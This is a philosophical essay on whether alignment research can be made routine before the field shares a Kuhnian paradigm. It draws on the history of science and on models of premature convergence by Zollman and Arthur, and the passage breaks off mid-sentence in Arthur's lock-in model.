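# Does research need a shared paradigm before it can be made routine? Kuhn's normal science and AI alignment

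## Normal science, routine work and the question for alignment research

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for what most scientists do for most of their careers, which is to solve puzzles within a framework they take for granted. He argued that a field can work this way only once its members share a model of what a solved problem looks like.

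Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. It includes training methods, tests meant to catch a model deceiving its users, and mathematical theories of what a goal-directed system is. People in the field often say that it has no shared model of success yet, and some conclude that it can't become routine work for many people until it has one.

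That conclusion matters because the field has more willing newcomers than people able to supervise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in technical AI safety, the wider field around alignment, in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Employers and funders told MATS Research, which runs one such fellowship, that quality suffers when a senior researcher mentors too many juniors. One proposed remedy is to make part of the research routine. A supervisor who now discusses every choice of question, method and test with each junior could then give them written steps and check their work.

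Research can be run in parallel without being routine. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued for more parallel work, partly because there may be too little time for the existing teams to do it in sequence, and partly because a spread of research agendas is less likely to fail all at once for the same reason. But ten teams on ten different plans need ten people who can set a plan and judge its results, and the field is short of such people. If the work were routine, one of them could direct many others.

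The objection to the remedy combines Kuhn's condition with a diagnosis of the field. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic, using the American Psychological Association's definition of a science that has yet to reach consensus about its subject matter and how to approach it. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from a group that works on the theory of goal-directed systems, makes the milder claim that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems but lack agreed concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. If both Kuhn's condition and this diagnosis are right, routine alignment research looks premature. But the diagnosis alone doesn't establish that. Kidd also accepts it, and lists it among his reasons for wanting more people working on more plans.

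### Kuhn's vocabulary

Kuhn's central term, "paradigm", was ambiguous from the start. One sympathetic reader of the first edition counted at least twenty-two senses of the word. In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn attributed most of these to careless style and kept two.

In the wide sense, a paradigm is all the theories, methods, values and instruments that a research community shares. For eighteenth-century students of mechanics, this included Newton's laws, the mathematics for applying them, the accepted apparatus and a preference for numerical predictions. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that researchers learn from and use as a model for solving others, such as the ball on an inclined plane that physics students work through.

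According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles to a research tradition, suggests ways of attacking them, and supplies the standard by which people judge proposed solutions. The standard bears most directly on supervision, because a junior who can compare a result with an accepted success has some way to judge it without having to ask somebody.

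For Kuhn, a puzzle is a problem that people expect to have a solution and that comes with accepted limits on what counts as one. A jigsaw meets both conditions. Pieces mixed at random from two boxes meet neither very well, since they may not fit together at all. Arranging the pieces of a good jigsaw into a pretty picture doesn't solve it, even if the result is nicer than the picture on the lid. Whether a problem is a puzzle doesn't depend on its importance, and Kuhn gives a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that may not be puzzles. The alignment of very capable AI systems, taken whole, looks more like those two problems than like a jigsaw, because nobody can promise that a solution exists and people disagree about what would count as one, though smaller questions within it may well be puzzles.

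Normal science is research that solves puzzles inside a framework its practitioners take for granted. Work on the gravitational constant is a good example. Newton's theory implied that the constant existed, and between 1741 and 1901 experimenters measured it about two dozen times, each trying to find its value more accurately without questioning whether it existed.

Schindler argues in *Normal Science* against the common view that normal science is dogmatic. On his reading, scientists have good grounds for their commitment to a paradigm and deal pragmatically with anomalies, the results that don't fit. He finds no textual evidence for the dogmatic view. This is slightly in tension with Kuhn's remark that normal science "often suppresses fundamental novelties", though Kuhn immediately added that the suppression does not last very long.

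In a pre-paradigmatic field, rival schools disagree on fundamentals and no exemplar guides most of the work, as in the study of light before Newton. The label is slightly misleading, because Kuhn withdrew in the postscript the suggestion that such schools have no paradigms. He now held that each school has one, and that the kind of paradigm changes when a field matures. The later kind picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever worker will succeed. He also made the relevant groups much smaller than "physics" or "chemistry", estimating that a typical community has perhaps a hundred members. So a field can lack a shared exemplar while a group inside it has one, and such a local exemplar is important to the argument about alignment.

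Routinizing research means organizing it so that trained people, or machines, can do it by known steps with little expert supervision. Most normal science, as Kuhn describes it, does not work this way. A researcher can often foresee a project's result in great detail, but how to reach it remains in doubt, and finding the way takes ingenuity. Some scientific work is repetitive, such as computing tables of planetary positions or taking further readings with an existing instrument. Kuhn reports that scientists spurn this work, even though its data may be just as significant, and regard some of it as "hack work" for engineers and technicians.

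This leaves a gap in the objection. Kuhn made a shared model of success the condition for normal science, but the remedy for the supervisor shortage requires routine work, which only partly overlaps with normal science. Kuhn's definitions don't settle whether routine work needs the same condition or only a lesser one, such as a clear manual and a trustworthy instrument.

### Four things that a field can standardize

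To standardize something is to fix it for common use, and people who argue about standardization often have different things in mind. A laboratory that tests drinking water has examples of four of them.

A research field can standardize its tools and data formats. For example, everyone who collects samples can use the same type of sterile bottle and record results in a table with the same columns, so that records from different towns can be compared.

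A lab that tests tap water for bacteria can standardize its procedures. Technicians run the tap for two minutes, keep the bottle cold, incubate the sample overnight at a set temperature, and count the colonies. A new technician can learn this in a few days without knowing much microbiology.

A central office can set both a task and the way to measure success at it. For example, it might send every laboratory the same twenty samples, some clean and some contaminated, and rank the laboratories by how many they classify correctly. Machine learning researchers call this kind of arrangement a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and score on which people compare methods.

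It can also settle the problem framing, which states what is to be solved and what would count as solving it. Here the framing might be that water is safe to drink when a sample contains fewer than a set number of bacteria of a certain kind. If the town's pipes then leach lead, the bottles will still be sterile, the technicians will still follow every step, and the laboratory may still come top of the ranking, but none of this will address the lead because the framing covers only bacteria.

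In alignment research, the four might be a common file format for recorded conversations with a model, a written procedure for probing a model for dishonest answers, a benchmark that scores honesty, and agreed criteria for calling a model honest.

A field can settle some of these and leave others open, so researchers can agree on tools without agreeing on the deepest questions. Kuhn treats commitments to instruments and their proper use as separate from commitments to laws and theories. He notes that chemists in the early nineteenth century worked with the same rules for combining weights while disagreeing about whether atoms existed.

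A measure is harder to separate from the framing behind it. Kuhn's example is an instrument for measuring the wavelength of light. Its builder has to show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it attaches to spectral lines are wavelengths as defined in that theory. If he can't, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing at all. The same goes for the water test and for a score of a model's honesty. Whoever adopts the score also adopts, knowingly or not, a view about what honesty is. Adopting a file format involves much less commitment of this kind. The four kinds of standardization therefore probably differ in how safe and how hard they are to achieve early.

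They also differ in how hard they are to change. The water laboratory can switch to a new bottle within a week, but changing its framing would require new tests, new equipment and probably new staff, and it could no longer compare this year's figures with those from the last thirty years. Lock-in occurs when such difficulties keep an early choice in place even though a better one is available.

### Three claims and what would count against them

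The objection to routine alignment research comes in several strengths, and evidence against one version can leave another untouched.

The strong claim is that a field cannot make any of its research routine until it shares a paradigm. This is easy to test in principle, because one well-documented counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a field with rival schools and no common exemplar, in which trained people still did research by known steps with little expert supervision.

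A defender of the strong claim can always reply that any field with routine work must have had a paradigm. The claim is then true by definition and has no implications for alignment. Kuhn admitted to a similar circularity. He had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. His solution was to identify the community first, by independent means, and then look for what its members have in common. A fair test of the strong claim must likewise establish from the disputes of the time whether a field lacked a paradigm before examining how it organized its work.

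According to the weak claim, people can routinize research without a field-wide paradigm, but their work adds little lasting knowledge unless they share at least a local exemplar. Routine work in a divided field is therefore not evidence against the claim. It would count against the claim if researchers without even a local exemplar produced a body of routine results that later researchers, including those of other schools, kept using after the theories had changed. It would also count against the claim if, over many cases, groups with a local exemplar produced no more lasting knowledge than groups without one.

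Two terms in the weak claim need strict definitions. "Lasting" has to mean that later researchers still rely on the result, since a group can produce many papers or a lot of data that nobody ever uses. A local exemplar has to be a solved problem that the group accepts as a success. If any worked example in an instruction manual counted, every group with a manual would have an exemplar, and the claim could never be shown false.

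The lock-in claim is that standardizing research before a paradigm exists tends to fix a wrong framing of the problem in place, whether or not the work becomes routine. Alignment researchers already discuss a related worry. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* wants newcomers to be told that work within the current approach is more tractable and better funded than theory and gives more feedback, but is also inevitably "streetlighting", like looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is there.

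The lock-in claim describes a tendency, so no single case can refute it. Evidence against it would have to show that fields that standardized early later changed their framing without much difficulty, and about as readily as fields that had waited. A single persistent framing doesn't confirm the claim either, since it may last because it is right. Showing lock-in requires a better alternative that people knew of at the time, and signs that the difficulty of switching kept them from adopting it. It also matters which of the four things the field had standardized. A field that agreed early on file formats and stayed flexible about everything else provides very little evidence about the danger of agreeing early on a benchmark.

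The strong claim and the lock-in claim often appear together, but they are somewhat in tension. If early routine work were impossible, attempts at it would tend to stall before many people had built careers and equipment around them, so a wrong framing would be easier to abandon. It could still outlast the failed attempts, for instance in a benchmark that people kept using after the programme it came from had ended. The lock-in worry is most serious if the strong claim is false and a divided field can quickly and easily make its work routine around a framing that nobody has had time to check.

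## Kuhn's argument that routine research needs a shared model of success

Kuhn makes his argument across chapters II to V of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, mostly through historical examples. A reader can reconstruct it in six steps.

1. Nobody can interpret a collection of facts without some beliefs about theory and method, even if these are only implicit. People need them to decide which facts to select, how to evaluate them and what to criticize.
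2. Where researchers share no such beliefs, every fact that might bear on the subject seems equally relevant. They collect whatever lies ready to hand, and the collecting is close to random.
3. Each researcher then brings in beliefs from elsewhere, such as a philosophical system, another science or the accidents of his own life. Rival schools form, and every author has to rebuild the field from its foundations before he can report anything.
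4. Occasionally one school achieves something impressive enough to attract most of the next generation and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems.
5. That achievement becomes an exemplar, and researchers take their problems, methods and standards from it.
6. They can now stop arguing about fundamentals, start where the textbook leaves off, and study small questions in great detail. This is normal science, and without step 5 they could not have begun it.

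The evidence for step 2 comes largely from the seventeenth-century "natural histories" of Francis Bacon and his followers. Their lists of facts about heat included both heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, and the warmth of dung heaps, which was long too complicated for any theory to explain. They also left out details that later proved important. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity include the fact that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it.

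Kuhn allows exceptions. In ancient statics, dynamics and geometrical optics, facts collected with very little guidance were clear enough to lead to a first paradigm. He also notes that early scientists took many facts from crafts such as medicine, calendar making and metallurgy, because nobody would have come across them casually. These crafts slightly complicate any use of the six steps against routine work. Metalworkers taught each other reliable procedures for centuries without a theory of metals, and those procedures produced information that scientists could use. Kuhn doesn't count this work as research, but it resembles what the word "routine" suggests.

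### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's most fully developed example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. They read each other's work and all drew on the general belief that nature consists of small particles in motion, but this did not settle which electrical effects to explain first. Some considered attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing fundamental. They treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Others considered repulsion as fundamental as attraction, and had just as much trouble with conduction. Those who started from conduction thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining many of the attractions and repulsions.

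Those who believed electricity was a fluid had the idea of bottling it. This led at least two people, working independently in the 1740s, to develop the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge and can give a violent shock. Kuhn thought that someone exploring nature casually might never have found it.

The historian John Heilbron, once Kuhn's student, gives a messier account in *Electricity in the 17th and 18th Centuries* (1979). The Leiden version of the jar owed a lot to Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who was repeating a professor's attempts to electrify water in a glass. Cunaeus didn't know the experts' rule that the vessel should stand on an insulator, so he held it in his hand, which served as the outer conductor that the device needs. The fluid theory gave people a reason to put electricity into a bottle, but the jar worked because Cunaeus broke that rule.

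Benjamin Franklin then explained the jar by treating electricity as a single fluid, of which a charged body has too much or too little. He held that charging a jar adds fluid on one side of the glass and removes the same amount from the other. This explanation was the best argument for his theory, even though the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. According to Kuhn, electricians became able to take the foundations of their field for granted sometime between 1740 and 1780. They stopped restating first principles, picked out a few effects to study closely and built special equipment for them. Franklin wrote that Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

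Earlier researchers who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb already supposed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges. He found that this force falls with the square of the distance. The result surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

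Electricians never agreed completely. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids rather than one, and electricians stayed divided about it for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could decide the question, and both camps went on using Franklin's results. So the agreement that mattered was about which problems Franklin had solved, and it didn't require electricians to agree about what electricity is.

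This history fits the idea that an exemplar makes research more efficient, but it gives less support to the strong claim. The Leyden jar was a lasting result from a divided field. Within about a year, experimenters across Europe were making jars and giving shocks with them, though they did not yet agree on how the jars worked. Most of this was demonstration rather than research, but people were following known steps without a common theory, and the jars they made were the apparatus Franklin worked with.

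### What the 1969 revision does to the strong claim

Kuhn's later view that the early schools had paradigms of their own was less of a reversal than it looks, because he had already written in the 1962 preface that each school is guided by "something much like a paradigm" and that having one is not quite enough to make a field mature. In the postscript, he made this aside his official position.

Kuhn's revised account is a problem for the strong claim that a field can't make any research routine before it has a paradigm. The claim applies only to fields without a paradigm, and on the revised account there are none. A defender can say that the early schools lack the right kind of paradigm, but Kuhn describes that kind mainly by what it does for puzzle-solving. The claim then becomes that puzzle-solving requires the kind of paradigm that makes it possible, which is not very informative.

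A more independent sign of maturity is the number of schools, which Kuhn says usually falls to one after a notable achievement. Using this sign keeps his claim from being circular, but turns it into a historical generalization about when efficient work began in physics and chemistry. It doesn't explain why one school couldn't have begun such work earlier on its own. In the postscript, Kuhn says that a paradigm governs, in the first instance, a group of practitioners rather than a subject matter, and that a scientific revolution may take place among fewer than twenty-five people. Even in the original text, he says that evidence of progress before the transition to maturity is hard to find "except within schools". Kuhn never concluded that a single school in a divided field can do full normal science, but little in his account rules it out.

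Margaret Masterman, a Cambridge researcher on language and computing, did draw something like that conclusion. She was the sympathetic reader who had counted the senses of "paradigm". Her paper *The Nature of a Paradigm* appears in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave that grew out of a 1965 London symposium on Kuhn's book. She sorted the senses into world-views, a community's accepted achievements, and concrete devices that people can use to solve puzzles, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy. She thought the devices were basic, because a group can have one before it has a theory.

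Masterman also complained that Kuhn had confused fields that have no paradigm with fields that have too many. She counted psychology and the social sciences among the second kind. In such fields, a subfield grows up around a technique, and puzzle-solving within it can become quite advanced. But each technique defines the subject more narrowly than people intuitively understand it, and the definitions clash. Researchers therefore keep arguing about fundamentals, and the field as a whole makes no long-run progress.

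This is close to the weak claim but more pessimistic, since she doubted that local exemplars together achieve much. Kuhn called her criticism "particularly cogent" and gave the concrete exemplar a separate name. Her picture of fields with too many paradigms is plausible, but her paper gives little evidence for it. If it is right, a local exemplar is enough for a group to make research routine, but people outside the group need something more to use the results.

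### Learning from examples, and the TEA laser

Kuhn argues in the chapters *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* and *The Priority of Paradigms* that an exemplar is more than a set of rules that a field could write down and hand to its juniors. Scientists can agree that Newton or Lavoisier solved a group of problems and still disagree, sometimes without noticing, about what makes the solutions good. Most are little better than laymen at describing the foundations of their field, but they show through successful research that they have learned them.

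Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, is the postscript's main example. A student can recite $f = ma$ without being able to solve anything with it. For a body in free fall the law becomes

$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$$

and for a simple pendulum it becomes

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $s$ the distance fallen, $l$ the length of the pendulum, $\theta$ its angle and $t$ the time. For a gyroscope the family resemblance is harder still to see. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then couldn't do the problems at the end of it. According to Kuhn, they get past this when they see a new problem as like one they have already solved, and that skill is most of what the exercises teach.

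Researchers extend a science in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealized pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli then treated water leaving a tank as if each particle could rise like a weight released from Huygens's pendulum, and so derived the speed of the flow. All three relied on the same principle, "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn says these words are nearly useless to someone who has not worked through the problems.

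Explicit rules become important when researchers are unsure of their exemplars. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* and its sequel say that before a field has a paradigm, researchers argue often and at length about legitimate methods and standards, and that these arguments do more to define schools than to produce agreement. A detailed code of method in a divided field may therefore be a sign that the field lacks an exemplar.

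In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. No group succeeded using written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had built a working laser. Go-betweens who had not built one could not pass on the skill, and even contact with a successful builder didn't guarantee success. Some builders had also got crucial details right without realizing that they mattered, such as keeping the electrical leads to one part of the device short, as Collins describes in *Changing Order* (1985).

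These laboratories met all the conditions in Kuhn's argument. They shared the physics, had a published success to imitate, and could easily tell whether their own laser worked. They still needed somebody to show them how to make it work. So a shared model of success may be necessary for routine work without doing much to relieve the shortage of supervisors. It does change what supervisors have to do. A junior who can see that the laser doesn't fire needs help getting it to fire, but not judging the result. Where nobody agrees what a working device would look like, the junior also needs help judging the result.

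Companies were soon selling TEA lasers, and a customer could use one without meeting its inventors. The skill had been built into a standard instrument instead of written in a manual. A divided field can do the same if someone in it can build an instrument that others have reason to trust.

### Measurement and the theory behind it

In *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* (1961), Kuhn considered whether such trust is possible without a settled theory. He argued that scientists can rarely go from measurements to laws. To find a numerical regularity, they normally have to know which regularity they are looking for and design their instruments accordingly. *Quotation of the Day* (2013), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reproduces the passage and adds that the social sciences have an even harder time because they study more complex phenomena.

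Part of the reason is that no experiment gives exactly the predicted number. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, explain how Kuhn made a serious point of this laboratory joke. Scientists need a standard of "reasonable agreement" between prediction and result, and the standard differs from field to field. In spectroscopy, which studies wavelengths of light, it meant agreement in the first six or eight digits. In the theory of how bright stars are, agreement within a factor of ten was often enough. No general rule produces these standards. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, uses Kuhn's example of a textbook table that sets a predicted 1.414 beside a measured 1.418. The table is in effect an exemplar for judging results, because students learn from it what the profession accepts as agreement and cannot look this up anywhere else.

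The chemist John Dalton's theory of atoms shows how theory can come before good data. Before it, measurements of the weights in which substances combine were complex and inconsistent. Afterwards, chemists knew what they were looking for, adjusted their techniques, and got better numbers. Bloor points out that Kuhn compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The process seems likely to lock in mistakes, since people who adjust their instruments until the results agree with a theory will tend to find agreement. Kuhn answered that some discrepancies survive every attempt to remove them, and that only precise work makes these visible. Bokulich and Bocchi cite the orbit of Uranus, whose departures from Newtonian predictions led to the discovery of Neptune.

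The thesis concerns refined measurement, not experiment in general, as Bloor notes, and Kuhn hedged it with "rarely" and "normally". The history of the thermometer is a well-known counterexample. A paradigm also doesn't automatically bring standard measurements with it. By the late 1920s physics had been a mature science for two centuries, but its fundamental constants still weren't standardized. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, found that his colleagues were using inconsistent values. He went back to other people's raw data to standardize them, and moved one published figure for the speed of light from 299,710 to 299,790 kilometres per second.

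The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about scores in a field like alignment research. Without a theory, researchers have no obvious way to tell whether an unexpected number comes from a faulty instrument or is a discovery.

### Urgent goals and mature theories

Alignment researchers mostly choose their problem because they think it needs solving, which Kuhn regarded as a handicap. He thought natural scientists make fast progress partly because they are insulated from the public and can take up problems they have good reason to think they can solve. He contrasted them with engineers, doctors and many social scientists, who pick problems for their importance whether or not they have the tools to solve them. A paradigm can even cut a community off from socially important questions that its members can't state as puzzles.

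Kuhn says new sciences have usually acquired their journals, societies and place in the curriculum along with their first shared paradigm. He exempts medicine, technology and law, because they exist mainly to meet a social need. This exception covers only the outward signs of a profession, and he doesn't say that a social need can replace an exemplar. Given this exception, fellowships and conferences on alignment are weak evidence that the field has matured.

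In the 1970s a group at a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg, near Munich, turned this side of Kuhn into a theory of research policy. Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn presented it in English in *Finalization in Science* (1976). They divided a discipline's development into an exploratory phase, a phase in which researchers complete its basic theory, and a phase after that theory is mature. Only in the last phase, they held, is "finalization" possible, by which they meant a process in which outside goals guide the development of theory itself. In fluid dynamics, one of their examples, the needs of aircraft builders could direct the development of special theories of flow once physicists had the basic equations. In their view, while a basic theory is still incomplete, its own problems have to determine what researchers work on. The group allowed that practical goals can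 also direct exploratory research, but thought that such research proceeds largely by trial and error.

Historical cases make the thesis doubtful as a general rule. Sadi Carnot wanted to know how much work a steam engine can get from heat, and his 1824 answer helped to found thermodynamics, decades before the theory was mature. Kuhn mentions that the need for a better calendar helped to turn an astronomical anomaly into the crisis that Copernicus faced. It is also hard to know when a theory is finished, since many physicists in the late nineteenth century thought theirs nearly was. Other German critics attacked the thesis as a licence for the state to plan science, but that objection has no bearing on whether steering research works.

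Even if the Starnberg group was right, its thesis is about how theory is guided, not about routine work. Trial and error is fairly easy to divide into written steps. The thesis would predict that alignment researchers can organize a great deal of trial and error now, but that it will not grow into a general theory merely because people need one.

### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances when people propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. In *Normal Science and its Dangers*, his contribution to the 1970 volume, he agreed with Kuhn that normal science exists but deplored it. He called the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", somebody who had learned a technique without asking why it worked, and he thought science would be in danger if such people became the norm. He also denied that one theory usually dominates a field, because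 rival theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity.

Kuhn's opening paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume argued that Popper mistook rare episodes for the whole of science. He said that scientists do test things in ordinary research, but they test their own guesses about a puzzle, and when a guess fails, colleagues blame the scientist and not the theory. Popper had traced science back to the critical debates of the early Greek philosophers. Kuhn replied that such debates are typical of philosophy, and that a field becomes a science when its members give them up. He also argued that normal research shows scientists where a theory is weak and how to test it. In the postscript, Kuhn replied that he agreed with the history of theories of matter but didn't accept it as a counterexample, because until about 1920 these theories were tools that many specialist groups used, and no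 single community had them as its subject.

Kuhn and Popper's dispute is mostly about whether routine is good for science, so it doesn't settle whether routine needs a paradigm. But Popper's worry applies to any plan for training many people quickly. Kuhn conceded that scientific education is narrow and rigid and doesn't prepare people to find a fresh approach. He thought this harmless to the community as long as it has a generation to change its mind, but people who expect very capable AI systems soon can't count on having that long.

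### Which claims the text supports

Kuhn's text gives little support to the strong claim that routine work requires a paradigm. He says that puzzle-solving requires one, but he doesn't count the most repetitive work in science as puzzle-solving. In the same 1970 paper, he discusses astrologers, who had a craft with rules to apply. They could explain a failed forecast in many ways, but none of these explanations gave them a puzzle whose solution would improve the next forecast. Kuhn therefore accepted that trained people could follow known steps in a field he did not consider a science, though he thought the work led nowhere.

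The weak claim fits the historical cases much better. Kuhn wrote in that paper that puzzle-solving requires criteria for success which practitioners share "for that group and for that time", and a group can be small. The believers in an electrical fluid, the progress within schools and Masterman's subfields are all consistent with his condition if the criteria need only be shared within such a group. But his evidence is thin. He drew nearly all his cases from the physical sciences, chose fields that eventually succeeded, and never compared schools that had a solved problem to imitate with schools that had none.

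Kuhn does not argue directly for the lock-in claim, and one passage in his account of electricity counts against it. He quotes with approval Bacon's saying that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", which suggests that a wrong framing may be better than none if people share it and work it out in detail. But he was writing about agreement that researchers had reached because somebody had solved a problem. In *Reflections on My Critics*, his closing reply in the 1970 volume, he said that social scientists misread him if they hoped to improve their fields by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. He knew of no therapy that would turn an immature field into a science. He thus predicts that standardizing a framing early will fail to produce a mature science, but leaves open how hard the framing would be to remove afterwards.

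## Mathematical models of a field that converges too early

Kuhn left open how hard it would be to undo a wrong early choice. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models in which a group settles on the worse of two options even though every member behaves sensibly. None of these models describes alignment research, but they let us identify exactly what causes the mistake and what would correct it.

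### Dropping the better approach after a few trials

The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe a real field. Researchers have an old approach that they know succeeds half the time. A new approach truly succeeds 60 percent of the time, but nobody knows this. At the start they treat every possible success rate for the new approach as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, their best estimate of its success rate is

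$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

They drop the new approach if this estimate is below one half, which happens whenever $s$ is less than $n/2$.

After five trials they therefore drop it if they have seen zero, one or two successes. The probability of this is

$$0.4^5 + 5(0.6)(0.4)^4 + 10(0.6)^2(0.4)^3 = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 \approx 0.32$$

After fifty trials they drop it if they have seen 24 successes or fewer, and the probability falls to

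$$\sum_{s=0}^{24}\binom{50}{s}(0.6)^s(0.4)^{50-s} \approx 0.06$$

Sensible people abandon the better approach about 32 percent of the time after five trials and about 6 percent after fifty.

Both figures assume that the researchers judge the better approach only at the end. If they judge after every trial, a failure on the first trial is enough to make them abandon it, since their estimate is then one third. They eventually abandon it if failures ever outnumber successes, which has probability $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds.

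The mistake tends to last because once everyone has gone back to the old approach, nobody gathers the evidence about the new one that would show they were wrong. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if the new approach were worse but had a lucky start, people would keep using it, see it fail and go back to the old one.

### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

Now suppose that five laboratories each run five trials. If they pool the 25 results, they all drop the better approach about 15 percent of the time. If they don't share results, each laboratory has a 32 percent chance of dropping it, but all five drop it only about 0.3 percent of the time ($0.317^5$). In nearly every case, at least one laboratory keeps working on the better approach and can later show the others what they missed.

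The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) studies this effect in networks of simulated researchers. It starts with four medical researchers who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. Only the two who favour the new treatment test it. It is in fact better, but both tests happen to count slightly against it, an outcome with a probability of 0.16. When all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favour the old treatment, so none of them tests the new one again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would still have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test.

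Zollman's simulations adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better, uses whichever method she thinks is better, and updates by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of her connections. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method or when everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better. Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds one researcher connected to everybody, and in the complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Researchers reached the truth most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network.

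He then ran every possible network of three to six researchers 10,000 times each. The share of possible connections that a network contained predicted its failures better than any other standard measure, and four of the five most reliable six-person networks would split in two if a single connection were cut. Dense networks were much faster, though, and spread good news as quickly as bad.

The sparse networks preserve what philosophers of science call "transient diversity". *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines it as a period in which a community explores rival theories in parallel long enough to find the best one and converge on it. A community needs both the exploration and the convergence. In a later version of the model, Zollman found that stubborn initial beliefs protect a group from converging too early about as well as poor communication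 does. But when he combined strong stubbornness with poor communication, many groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea beyond science. Many things that improve a team's solutions, such as people's inertia, errors in passing on an idea or a sparse network, seem to work because they keep the team exploring several options for a while.

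Zollman's historical example was the peptic ulcer. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients, using a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, and concluded that bacteria can't live in the human stomach. Bacteria turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, but few people worked on that hypothesis again until the late 1970s. The case fits the model less well than it seems, because medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper suggests that most researchers had already given up on bacteria by then.

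### How often the effect occurs

Zollman believed the ranking of the three networks held for any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested this in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by running the cycle and the complete network at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. Zollman had used success rates of 0.5 for the old method and 0.501 for the new one, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525.

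The advantage also shrank in larger groups. Among 100 researchers at Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle found it in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. With fewer trials per round, however, the cycle's advantage grew. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that poor communication helps only when learning is difficult, which happens when the group is small, the samples are small or the methods are nearly equal. They never saw the effect reverse in this model, so when sparse networks didn't help, their main effect was to slow learning.

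I don't think this reply makes the problem go away, but it changes the remedy.

A group can avoid dropping a good method too early without hiding results from anyone. Some members can keep testing the option that looks worse, or the group can agree on how much data it needs before giving up on a method. Rosenstock and colleagues preferred both approaches to reduced communication because everyone still learns from all the data. A small field with few, expensive experiments probably resembles the models' difficult settings more than the easy ones, but such simple models only loosely match any real community.

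### Increasing returns and lock-in

In Zollman's model, the quality of the two methods is fixed, no matter who uses them. The economist Brian Arthur studied options that improve as more people adopt them, a pattern economists call increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he showed that chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the best.

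*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) introduces an early version of the model with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't care which side of the road they use, as long as others use the same one. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it. In the full model, people arrive one at a time in random order and must permanently choose technology A or B. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are as follows.

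| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r n_A$ | $b_R + r n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + r n_A$ | $b_S + r n_B$ |

Here $a$ and $b$ are the natural values of the technologies to each type, and $r$ is what each earlier adopter adds. (Arthur let this amount differ between the types.) An S-type gives up her natural preference and chooses A when

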